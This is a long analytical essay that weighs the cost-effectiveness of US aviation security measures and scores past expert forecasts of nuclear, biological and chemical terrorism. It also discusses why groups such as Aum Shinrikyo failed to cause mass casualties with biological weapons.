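The evidence is better for one of the failures, TSA's behaviour detection officers, who watched passengers for signs of deception and cost $200 million a year. GAO reviewed more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from such signs no better than chance, or only slightly better. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security concluded that TSA could not show that the programme was cost-effective. Stewart and Mueller's estimate that the officers stop 1% of bombers is therefore one of the few in these studies that rest on more than the researchers' own judgement.

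Their 30% for checkpoint screening is one of several guesses. Other researchers expected 50%, and a former TSA risk officer estimated 75% to 85%, but GAO's undercover testers often got bombs through. Raising the figure to 45% increases the return only from 15 to 19 cents on the dollar, because the checkpoints cost $3.5 billion a year.

### How the government did its own sums

Stewart and Mueller cite a 2006 break-even analysis by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Terrence O'Sullivan, who asked whether to protect airliners against surface-to-air missiles. The answer depends heavily on the loss from such an attack. A RAND study put the loss at more than $15 billion, and another group put it at $214 billion to $420 billion. With the second estimate, the probability of attack needed to justify the same defence is less than a fourteenth of what it is with the first. Stewart and Mueller think the second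 estimate is too high, partly because adding up the losses of separate industries can count the same money twice.

An analyst who trusts an estimate of the threat can also use break-even analysis to find the smallest risk reduction that would justify a security measure's cost. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND did this in 2008 for the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, which requires people entering the United States from neighbouring countries to show a passport or similar document. Their result depends on the accuracy of the terrorism risk model they used to estimate the threat.

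The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis in its own rules, including the one on body scanners. TSA proposed that rule in 2013, after a federal appeals court ordered it to let the public comment, but it kept its analysis of how much the scanners reduce risk classified, so the public could not check the most important number. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) objected in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* that neither law nor policy justified the secrecy, and that it undercut the legal requirement to publish such analyses. Without the risk reduction, an outsider can calculate how many bombings the scanners must avert to justify their cost, but not how many attempts there would have to be for the scanners to avert that many.

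TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), an earlier classified study that became public in 2024, compares the scanners with metal detectors alone and with metal detectors plus pat-downs. Its first version dates from June 2010, so Mueller and Stewart were wrong when they wrote in 2011 that, as far as they could see, nobody had done such a study. But it would not have satisfied them, because it finds the scanners more cost-effective "assuming a body-bomb attack", which leaves out how likely one is. That likelihood can determine whether the scanners are worth their cost. On Stewart and Mueller's average figures, the scanners avert nearly $2 billion of losses a year if a bomber tries every year, more than their cost of $1.2 billion, but less than $200 million a year if one tries every ten years.

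The scanner study was typical of the department. At the request of Congress, the US National Research Council reviewed how the department analysed risk. In 2010 it reported that the methods for natural disasters were "near state of the art", but it found no others good enough to support the department's decisions. It advised that "only low confidence should be placed in most of the risk analyses". Sometimes the reviewers could not tell what problem an analysis was meant to solve. They also criticised the department for ranking risks without estimating how large any of them was. Mueller and Stewart point out that New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, so a higher ranking does not show that a risk is large.

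The department often ranked possible targets by a method that could get even their order wrong. It gave each target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack, then added the two. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences that nobody would ever attack therefore ranked above one with 50 that terrorists were certain to attack, by 80 points to 70. Multiplying the likelihood by the consequences, as in any calculation of expected loss, would have given the first target a score of zero.

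A 2012 RAND review also criticized the Risk Management Analysis Tool, the computer model behind TSA's classified scanner study. According to Mueller and Stewart, RAND found that the model had thousands of inputs, many of which nobody could estimate precisely, and could give results that were "completely wrong". It took so long to run that analysts could not test how much the results depended on their assumptions. A break-even calculation has only three inputs, so anyone can change one and see how the result changes.

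### Attackers who go elsewhere or give up

Break-even analysis usually credits a security measure with the whole loss from an attack it prevents, even if the attacker then chooses a different target. For office buildings this may eliminate the benefit, since a bomber who finds one guarded can attack another nearby. Mueller and Stewart find that protecting an ordinary office building is hard to justify even without this problem, because under most conditions the chance of a large attack on it would have to be a thousand times higher than it is for the protection to be worth its cost.

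Displacement matters less when an attack on the protected target would be unusually damaging. Suppose airport security leads a bomber to attack a street instead of an airliner. If the airliner attack would have cost $25 billion and the street attack costs $500 million, as the Boston bombing did, the security has still prevented 98% of the loss. This favours protecting aircraft over ordinary buildings. The risk of displacement also favours police work, because an arrested plotter can't choose another target.

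An attacker might also keep the same target and find a way around the defences. Stewart and Mueller tested this with a 2016 case in which an airport worker in Somalia handed a bomb hidden in a laptop to a passenger who had already passed the checkpoint. The bomb exploded, but the aircraft survived. In their model, such an accomplice raises the chance that a determined group will bring down an American airliner from about 7% to 12%, though both figures rest on the same sort of guesses. The test shows that no single failure defeats the whole system, provided that the different kinds of security work independently.

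Deterrence is harder to assess for single measures because people who are deterred leave no record. By 2008 air marshals had made 59 arrests, none of them related to terrorism. That is consistent with marshals achieving nothing, but also with marshals frightening hijackers away. Hijackers cannot tell which flights have marshals, and a group that planned to seize four aircraft, as on September 11, would have about one chance in three of meeting marshals on at least one of them. To repay their cost by deterrence alone, marshals would have to deter one $50 billion attack every 42 years, so a quarter of a century without such an attack cannot show whether they do.

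Stewart and Mueller reply that the marshals fly on too few planes to deter many people. A better reply is that cheaper measures also deter hijackers. Putting a barrier on every aircraft costs about a ninetieth as much as the marshals, and leaves hijackers no chance of boarding a plane without one.

The objection is stronger for checkpoints. Stewart and Mueller attribute half of the checkpoints' cost to deterrence and leave that half out of the comparison. But their 15% yearly chance of an attempt comes from years in which every passenger went through a checkpoint. If the checkpoints closed, more people might try. The return of 15 cents on the dollar is therefore a reason to look for cheaper ways of screening, but it does not show that the country could safely do without screening.

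### Fear and the value of a life

Doubling the value of a life lost to terrorism, as the study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested, makes little difference to the results in the table. Cockpit doors are cost-effective at either value. The marshals cost $180 million per life saved, which is still nine times the regulators' upper limit after it is doubled to $20 million. Mueller and Stewart add that the doubled value already includes much of the indirect harm from an attack, such as fear. An analyst who doubles the value and then adds the cost of public anxiety would count some of that harm twice.

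Some of the harm from fear is measurable. By one estimate, 2,300 more Americans died on the roads up to the end of 2003 because they were afraid to fly or wanted to avoid the extra screening. That is not far short of the number killed on September 11. The deaths due to fear strengthen the case for preventing another such attack, but those due to screening count against the security measures. Security might also make people less afraid, but plain-clothes air marshals and barriers that most passengers never notice are unlikely to do so, and scanners could make passengers more anxious.

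Governments can also choose how to react. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about as great as America's on September 11, but Canada did not go to war over it. An analyst who counts the cost of a war as part of the loss from an attack is predicting how a future government will react.

Another objection is that a government may want to spend more than a catastrophe's expected cost to avoid it, just as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss. Under American budget rules, agencies should be risk neutral, which means valuing a 1% chance of losing $50 billion at $500 million. Unlike a homeowner, who can be ruined by a fire, a large government can absorb even a $200 billion loss.

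Stewart and Mueller allow for some caution by letting a measure cost up to three times its benefit. This rule comes from British workplace safety, where the factor can be as high as ten. With a factor of ten, checkpoint screening would also pass, but air marshals and behaviour detection would still fail. They found elsewhere that even a very risk-averse official has only a 48% chance of preferring to keep the marshals if the chance of an attack is 1% a year.

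Officials also have reason to be cautious because voters may blame them for any attack that follows a cut in security. The journalist James Fallows observed that a politician who wants less security can never be proved right. Yet the TSA has relaxed several rules without much protest. It began letting passengers carry small scissors in late 2005, though an attempt to relax the rule further in 2013 failed.

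Break-even analysis is most useful when there are good records to compare with its answer. The Los Angeles police cost $1.3 billion a year, and Mueller and Stewart calculate that this is worth spending if it saves 185 lives a year, valued at $7 million each. The city has about 300 murders a year and about as many road deaths, so it is easy to believe that there would be at least 185 more deaths without any police. For aviation, the method can rank a $13.5 million barrier above a $1.2 billion marshal service and show that the case for the marshals depends on deterrence that nobody has measured. But it cannot show how often hijackers would otherwise strike, which has to be estimated from the historical record or expert forecasts.

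## How accurate were forecasts of nuclear, biological and chemical terrorism?

Very large terrorist attacks are too rare for anyone to calculate a rate from past attacks, so governments relied on experts to estimate their probability. Several experts gave a probability and a deadline, and all of those deadlines have passed.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in 2004 that on the current path a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next ten years was "more likely than not". He had given a similar warning in 1995, with a deadline of 2000. A 2008 Cato Institute comment that drew on Mueller's work noted that he repeated the 2004 forecast in 2006, still with a ten-year window. In 2005 Bill Frist, then a senator, predicted an "inevitable" bioterrorist attack within ten years, a forecast quoted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009).

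The most detailed numerical forecasts came from Senator Richard Lugar, who had long worked to secure Soviet weapons. In late 2004 and early 2005 his staff asked 132 specialists how likely four kinds of attack were over the next five and ten years, and 85 replied. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalysed the answers, which on most questions ranged from zero to 100% or close to it. Lugar also put the risk of at least one WMD attack at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but Booker and colleagues could not work out where those two figures came from. His staff may have treated the four kinds of attack as independent and combined the median answers, which gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75), or 48%, for five years and 67% for ten.

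In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published a model that put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world at 29% over a decade. The model multiplies the chances of success at each step, from getting the material to setting off the bomb. Downes and Hobbs (2017) show in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that some of the inputs had little evidence behind them. Bunn assumed that a group trying to buy nuclear material on the black market had a 20% chance of success. He had only two cases to draw on, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and both had failed, a limitation he acknowledged. His 29% almost exactly matches the average answer in the Lugar survey, but his article cites the survey, so the two estimates may not be independent.

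In a 2008 paper, Mueller put the odds against a terrorist group setting off a nuclear explosion at more than three billion to one. He assumed the group would have to clear twenty hurdles, with one chance in three at each. The result depends almost entirely on that one-in-three guess. Raising the chance to two in three shortens the odds about a millionfold, to about 3,300 to one.

Downes and Hobbs say that expert estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism run from Mueller's one in three billion to Allison's more than one in two. The gap is enormous, but this exaggerates it a little, because Allison's figure covers ten years, or about 7% a year, and Mueller's covers a single attempt. They conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", with too little data for any number to mean much. They may be right that the estimates are imprecise, but a government deciding how much to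 spend on nuclear security still acts on some probability, and anyone can check a forecast that has a deadline.

The best-known deadline came from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress set up and whose nine members included Allison. Its report, *World at Risk* (2008), published that December after six months of work and more than 250 interviews, begins with the forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The Commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

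| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison: nuclear terrorist attack on America | 2004 | 2014 | Over 50% |
| Frist: bioterrorist attack | 2005 | 2015 | "Inevitable" |
| Lugar survey: nuclear explosion in an attack | 2005 | 2015 | Median 20%, average 29.2% |
| Lugar survey: biological attack with numerous deaths | 2005 | 2015 | Median 20%, average 32.6% |
| Lugar survey: chemical attack with numerous deaths | 2005 | 2015 | Median 15%, average 30.5% |
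| Lugar survey: radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 2005 | 2015 | Median 40%, average 39.8% |
| Bunn: nuclear terrorist attack | 2006 | 2016 | 29% |
| WMD Commission: terrorist use of a WMD | 2008 | End of 2013 | Over 50% |

According to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in the Lugar survey had happened by mid-2023. This means the nuclear forecasts by Allison and Bunn failed. The Commission's forecast failed too, unless "weapon of mass destruction" is defined very broadly.

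### How much does a missed forecast count?

Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of an attack in the next five years and another gives 5%. No attack comes. The first had given that outcome a 50% chance and the second 95%, so the evidence favours the second by

*0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9*

This number is the likelihood ratio. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now put the odds at 1.9 to 1 in favour of the second, or about 66%, which is a modest change after five years. If both repeat their forecasts and four five-year periods pass without an attack, the ratio is 1.9⁴, or about 13, and confidence in the second forecaster rises to 93%.

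The multiplication assumes that the periods are independent, and they may not be. A forecaster might see an even chance that some group already has the means to attack, and expect any such group to strike within five years. This forecaster also says 50%, but would expect no attack later if the first five years were quiet. After twenty quiet years the ratio is only 0.81 / 0.50, or 1.6. A run of misses is strong evidence against people who keep renewing the same forecast, as Allison did, and weaker evidence against someone who made it once.

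Taken alone, therefore, the Commission's missed forecast should shift a reader's opinion only slightly. Frist's should shift it more. If "inevitable" means a 99% chance, a decade without an attack is 95 times as likely under a rival's forecast of 5% as under Frist's.

The Lugar survey is harder to score because the experts disagreed so much. Booker and colleagues calculated how likely four quiet five-year periods would be if an expert's estimate had applied to each of them. The chance is 4% for an expert who said 55%, 52% for one who said 15%, and 81% for one who said 5%. So twenty quiet years are strong evidence against the highest estimates but barely help distinguish 15% from 5%. On the five-year nuclear question, about two-thirds of the experts gave answers below 20%.

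Booker and colleagues are too harsh on the experts' predictions, which they call poor partly because so few experts answered at or near zero. By their own calculation, if the experts' average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within five years (16.4%) was right, there was a 61% chance of fifteen years without one. They compare this to flipping a coin, but it means that the absence of an attack is roughly what the experts' figure would lead anyone to expect. The estimates for all four kinds of attack together are harder to defend, because the same method gives only about an 8% chance that none would happen in fifteen years, if they are independent.

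Booker and colleagues illustrated how far the years without attacks should have lowered the experts' estimates. They started with the full spread of answers and updated it to account for the absence of attacks. The five-year nuclear estimate fell from 16.4% to 12.8%, and the ten-year estimate from 29.2% to 23.2%. Someone who started with the experts' views would have had reason to lower the estimates by about a fifth, but not to discard them.

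The same experts also estimated how many more countries would get nuclear weapons. Their median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, had done so by 2025. This is better evidence of a tendency to overestimate than the absence of a single rare attack, because an estimate of the number of countries could miss by a wide margin.

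The record is too short to settle whether Bunn's or Mueller's estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism is right. Twenty years without an attack had about a 50% chance at Bunn's rate and were almost certain at Mueller's near-zero rate, so they favour Mueller's estimate by only 2 to 1. It would take almost ninety years without an attack to favour it by 20 to 1.

### Does a chlorine bomb count?

From October 2004, insurgents in Iraq put chlorine cylinders in truck bombs. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) reports that the explosions dispersed the gas so thoroughly that it had little effect as a chemical weapon, and that the effort ended in 2006 or 2007. The Islamic State began using chlorine in 2014 and mustard gas in 2015. One private count lists 76 chemical incidents in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017, with very few reported casualties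 and no reported deaths, although Leitenberg suspects the count is inflated.

All of these attacks used CBRN weapons. Anyone who predicted that terrorists would use chemicals as weapons by 2015 was right, and terrorists were already doing so when Lugar published his survey. But Lugar asked about attacks with "numerous fatalities", and a truck bomb that would have killed as many people without the chlorine is not a weapon of "mass destruction" in any sensible sense.

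The Commission's wording was more open to dispute. The five years it covered fell between the two campaigns. Mauroni (2014), who directed the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, checked the forecast in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* a week after the deadline. Mauroni found anthrax hoaxes and a few abortive attempts to use ricin, a plant poison, but no terrorist WMD incident anywhere in the world, unless one used the FBI's definition, which includes explosives and any amount of chemical, biological or radiological material. By that definition the forecast was almost bound to come true, since terrorists set off bombs every year.

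Henry Sokolski, a member of the Commission who ran a research centre on nuclear proliferation, saw the problem at once. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that he said the forecast depended on a government estimate, under which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". Bob Graham, the Commission's chairman, answered this kind of objection by pointing out that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars.

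Graham was right that panic and disruption belong in the expected loss. But the follow-up report by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) described the likely attack as one that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". This combined the probability of a small attack with the consequences of a huge one. If there is a 50% chance of a poisoned letter and a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, a CBRN attack is more likely than not, but nearly all the expected deaths come from the larger attack, whose probability the forecast doesn't help us estimate.

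### Hidden operatives and Iraqi weapons

Officials were also wrong about threats they believed already existed. The 2002 intelligence estimates of the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the United States ranged from 2,000 to 5,000. If there had been only 2,000, each with a 1% chance of attacking in any year, there would have been 20 attacks a year on average. Mueller and Stewart's 54 cases come to between four and five a year, and many involved people with no link to al-Qaeda. In 2005 ABC News described a secret FBI report that had found no evidence of hidden cells.

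The most consequential error concerned Iraq. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. The agencies had expressed high confidence in most of these judgements, so the error cannot be put down to bad luck, as a failed 50% forecast could be.

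By the time American troops left in 2011, the war had killed about 4,500 of them and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The Congressional Research Service put the cost to the federal budget at $815 billion by 2014. That is about eleven years of the extra domestic counterterrorism spending, or four times the loss that Mueller and Stewart assume for an attack like September 11. The intelligence error was only partly responsible for this cost, since the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein. But Iraq's supposed weapons were its main public argument for the war, and acting on a false alarm can cost more than the attack it is meant to prevent.

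Officials probably overestimated the weapons of other countries besides Iraq. According to Leitenberg, the official American count of countries with offensive biological weapons programmes rose from four in 1972 to ten in 1989 and thirteen in 2001, and officials, journalists and academics almost all spoke of steady growth. After the invasion of Iraq, the government removed Iraq, Libya and Cuba from the list and became much vaguer about the countries that remained. By 2008 its count was six. Leitenberg suspects that the true number had stayed roughly the same throughout.

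Analysts had a particular reason to overestimate Iraq's weapons programmes. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than American intelligence had believed. Because the agencies had underestimated that programme, they were slow to accept that it might no longer exist.

### Why the estimates ran high

Some of the causes are ordinary habits of thought. People judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and in the years after 2001 the World Trade Center attack and the anthrax letters were easy to picture. People also tend to find detailed stories more believable than vague ones. A plot in which terrorists buy uranium from a corrupt guard, smuggle it along a drug route and build a bomb in a rented workshop seems more likely than "terrorists get a nuclear bomb", even though each added detail can only lower the probability.

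Government exercises encouraged this. Leitenberg reports that Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise based on an imaginary smallpox attack, helped convince Vice President Dick Cheney of the danger of bioterrorism. In 2008 an official of the Department of Homeland Security presented Congress with a model of a biological attack on a city like Providence, Rhode Island, to illustrate "the current biological threat environment". Leitenberg objects that such a model shows how badly the city would suffer if somebody had the weapon, but contains no evidence that anybody does. In terms of RAND's formula, the model estimates vulnerability and consequence but leaves out threat.

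The daily Threat Matrix probably had a similar effect on senior officials. A new lead about a nuclear bomb makes a deeper impression than the news, weeks later, that an earlier lead came to nothing.

Officials also have an incentive to warn of unlikely attacks. Suppose an official expects to suffer twenty times as much from failing to warn of an attack as from a false alarm. It then makes sense to warn whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Such a warning isn't dishonest, but a listener who takes a warning given at that threshold to mean "probably" will overestimate the danger tenfold or more. The Commission openly recommended planning on this basis, arguing in its 2010 report that plans must assume that what is likely to happen will happen.

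Experts outside government have incentives too. Booker and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who pointed out that people already worried about national security are the most likely to become experts in it, and the journalist Carl Bialik, who added that a greater risk makes such expertise more valuable. Government funding may have reinforced this. By Leitenberg's count, the government authorised $57 billion for defence against biological weapons after the anthrax letters, and the agencies, research institutes and contractors that received it had good reason to want more.

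Expertise still has some value. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years. They had expected that specialists would be tempted to exaggerate the dangers they study but would still forecast better than generalists. The specialists did better on nuclear proliferation, but not on changes to national borders. An expert may therefore rank dangers well while overestimating all of them.

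The Lugar survey had other problems. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the danger of proliferation, chose experts whom he and his staff knew, and telephoned some himself to encourage them to reply. The questions ranged from microbiology to nuclear smuggling, and almost everyone answered almost all of them, so experts often answered questions outside their own field.

Some of those people were probably guessing. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12% of the answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. Booker and colleagues suspect that many experts simply wrote 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, but in the survey it counted as a forecast of a 50% chance. Answers between 50% and 59% contribute at least six percentage points to the overall average of about 27%.

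High answers like these also explain why the averages are higher than most of the medians. Newspapers tended to report the average. Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but 105 of the 119 documents that Booker and colleagues found citing it used it without serious criticism. Only 14 mentioned how widely the experts disagreed.

The Commission's forecast is harder to diagnose, because nobody has explained how the Commission arrived at "more likely than not". According to the Cato Institute comment, more than 100 pages contained no justification except that the Commission had talked to many experts. In 2010 the Commission gave four reasons: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had the reach and organisation to use them, and the materials and technology were spreading. These are reasons to think the danger was real and perhaps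 growing, but they don't explain why the chance was over 50% rather than 5%.

The third reason is also hard to reconcile with what the Commission had written earlier. In 2008, as Leitenberg notes, it accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary". Little more than a year later it considered biological weapons "well within their present capabilities". It supported this by saying that al-Qaeda would be able to make them if it recruited skilled scientists, but whether it could recruit them was the main uncertainty.

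### The government's model of bioterrorism

The Department of Homeland Security tried to be more systematic in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, finished in 2006, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. For each agent, experts estimated how likely terrorists were to acquire, produce and release it in various scenarios, and a computer model multiplied these estimates by the projected harm. According to Leitenberg, the model covered more than a million combinations of variables and gave extra weight to the worst outcomes.

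In 2008, the US National Research Council criticised the way the department's model treated terrorists. The method came from engineering, where a valve fails at a steady rate whatever the engineers do, but terrorists change their plans when defences change. As Downes and Hobbs explain the criticism, an expert who estimates the chance that terrorists will pick a particular weapon must already understand their whole strategy, which the model is supposed to reveal. The Council argued that the probabilities of terrorists' choices should be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs, and recommended modelling an intelligent adversary who adapts.

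Leitenberg thought this remedy would make the models even less realistic, because it assumed a clever opponent and no terrorist group had mastered even elementary microbiology. He objected mainly that the experts had almost no intelligence to base their numbers on. Groups sometimes expressed an interest in biological weapons but hardly ever mentioned a particular agent. In his 2018 review he added that the assessors assumed a high-quality weapon without asking who could have made it.

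The two criticisms are compatible. A model can let terrorists choose their best option while assuming that they are bad at biology, in which case they will usually choose a bomb or a gun. But neither the original model nor a more sophisticated one can make up for the lack of knowledge about terrorists' skills. Like the department's other rankings, the assessment also didn't show how large the overall danger was. The Council's panel found the government's method of measuring the bioterrorism risk unsound, yet in the same report it described bioterrorism as "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era".

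### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

Allison's forecast was conditional on "the current path", and the Commission's applied "unless the world community acts", so neither forecast failed if governments changed course. The estimates from Bunn and the experts in the Lugar survey can't be defended this way, because they had no such condition and should already have allowed for whatever precautions the forecasters expected.

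For biological weapons, the best evidence on whether the Commission's condition was met comes from the Commission itself. In January 2010, nearly a quarter of the way through the five-year forecast period, it gave the government an F, defined as "no attention or action taken", for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, and wrote that the risk had continued to grow. In 2014, after the deadline, Mauroni still thought that the United States had no viable programme against bioterrorism and that it would be hard to credit government policy for the lack of attacks. The predicted attack therefore did not happen even though the world had not acted decisively on the weapon that the Commission considered most likely.

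Much of the biodefence money went on vaccines, drugs and other ways to limit the harm from an attack. These might save many lives, but they would not stop anyone from trying, except perhaps by making an attack look less rewarding. The Commission had complained in 2008 that the government put too little effort into prevention.

Mauroni also allows that the American campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted any plans for such weapons. This is a more plausible defence of the forecast. But the campaign was seven years old when the Commission made its forecast, and its members knew about it. Only the later escalation, including the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011, could count as a change in policy after the forecast.

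The defence is stronger for nuclear weapons. Between 2010 and 2016, as Downes and Hobbs recount, governments held four summits on nuclear security and spent billions of dollars on it. Many reduced their use of highly enriched uranium, improved the guarding of nuclear sites and installed detectors. Even the Commission praised President Obama's efforts. If these measures halved the yearly risk implied by Allison's forecast, from about 7% to 3.5%, the chance of ten years without an attack would rise from 50% to 70%. A decade without an attack is plausible at either level of risk, so it cannot show whether the measures worked. Better evidence would be records of capable groups nearly getting enough material for a bomb but failing because of the new security. Only a handful of deliberate thefts of nuclear material are publicly known.

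It is also unclear how much of the protective work the forecasts prompted. The programme to secure Soviet weapons, which Lugar sponsored with Senator Sam Nunn, began in 1991, long before any of the forecasts in the table. Booker and colleagues looked for signs that the Lugar survey had influenced policy and found very few. Only three of the 119 documents citing it came from federal bodies, and two of those were records of congressional hearings. More often, people cited the survey to support what they already believed.

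Warnings can also add to the danger. In an April 1999 message that Leitenberg quotes, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, told a deputy that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

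## Why did groups with money and scientists fail to kill on a mass scale?

Followers of Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, spent years trying to kill people with biological weapons and apparently harmed nobody. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara decided that the Americans were deliberately exaggerating the danger of such weapons to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked.

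Bleek doubts that Washington was so cunning, but Aum's disappointing results were typical. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, found no attack by a non-state group that was unequivocally on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. The University of Maryland database it used lists 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state groups or individuals pursued CBRN weapons or tried to use them. Chemicals appear in 400 of the cases, biological agents in 107, radioactive material in 55 and nuclear weapons in 18, with some overlap. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, counted over 200 actual uses, of which only a handful caused mass casualties.

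Several things can stop a group that wants such a weapon. It may not know how to make one, or it may have read how but lack the tacit knowledge to do it. It may fail to get the materials. Its own organisation may hinder the work, especially if it has to operate in secret. And some attackers are not trying to kill thousands of people. The table gives the barrier that seems to have mattered most in each of the main cases.

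| Case | People and money | Deaths from the agent | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological weapons, 1990–95 | A cult with about $1 billion and many science graduates | None known | Materials, tacit skill, organisation |
| Aum's sarin attacks, 1994–95 | The same | 20 | Delivery, police pressure |
| Al-Qaeda's nuclear contacts, before September 2001 | A dismissed Pakistani nuclear scientist | None | Materials |
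| Chlorine bombs in Iraq, 2006–07 | An insurgent network | None, according to a CIA officer | Delivery, military pressure |
| Islamic State mustard gas, 2015–17 | About 30,000 fighters and a large tax base | Few or none | Probably skill |
| Ricin plots, 2003, 2018 and 2025 | Individuals or small cells | None | Choice of weapon, arrest |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 | Probably choice of goal |

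### Aum's biological weapons

Aum had the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known terrorist group. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported that the cult had assets of about $1 billion and probably 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia. Its "ministry" of science and technology had more than 300 members. The cult had recruited physicists, doctors and engineers, and its chief chemist reportedly joined because it had better laboratories than his university.

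Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Yuki, Hough and colleagues' *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The team interviewed imprisoned former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the project, describes its findings.

In 1990 the cult drove trucks around Tokyo and two American naval bases, spraying a liquid it believed contained botulinum toxin, a powerful poison made by bacteria. Danzig's team estimates that the cult produced 450 tonnes of the liquid in all. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

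Three years later the cult tried anthrax, releasing a mist from the roof of its building in Kameido, a residential part of Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that neighbours lodged 118 complaints about the smell in a single day. The cult refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials found no obvious danger to health. The bacteria were a strain used to vaccinate animals, and nobody caught anthrax.

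Bleek thinks both efforts most probably failed at the start, because the cult never had bacteria that could do much harm. If it had obtained harmful bacteria, he expects it would have struggled to grow them, infected its own members and failed to spread the material effectively. On this view, help with any single step would have made little difference. But Bleek's view of the later steps is a judgement, since nobody can observe how the cult would have handled bacteria it did not have.

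### Tacit knowledge

Aum had much more success with chemical weapons. It released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the deaths from the two attacks at 20. Thirteen of them were in Tokyo, where more than 6,000 people were injured. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the cult also murdered a follower with VX, another nerve agent, in December 1994. Bleek, however, describes its attempted assassinations with such agents as uniformly unsuccessful.

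Danzig attributed the contrast to tacit knowledge. When CNAS, a Washington research institute, published the study, he said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. This is plausible, but Aum's chief chemist was also better trained for his task than Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work. The chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, while Endo was a virologist trying to grow bacteria. A cult with a good bacteriologist and a poor chemist might have had the opposite results.

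Other scholars doubt that chemistry is so different. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites work that finds tacit knowledge in all scientific research. It also cites the sociologist Harry Collins, who thinks people need tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine that comes with a manual.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar who has interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, has made the fullest case for tacit knowledge as the main barrier to biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet institute's transfer of its anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The factory received samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff could not make the weapon. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside them, and adapting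 the process to the new site took another three years, bringing the whole transfer to five years.

In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise they are doing anything special, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. A terrorist group that recruits one expert or finds a good set of instructions therefore gets only part of what it needs.

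The Soviet example is strong evidence that instructions alone are not enough, because the people at Stepnogorsk were professionals with a state behind them. It is weaker evidence about how long a terrorist group would need. The Soviet Union wanted a reliable military weapon in industrial quantities, and a group that would settle for a few hundred deaths could accept much lower quality and quantity. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that the same obstacles held back smaller programmes, including South Africa's and Aum's, but there are few of these cases too.

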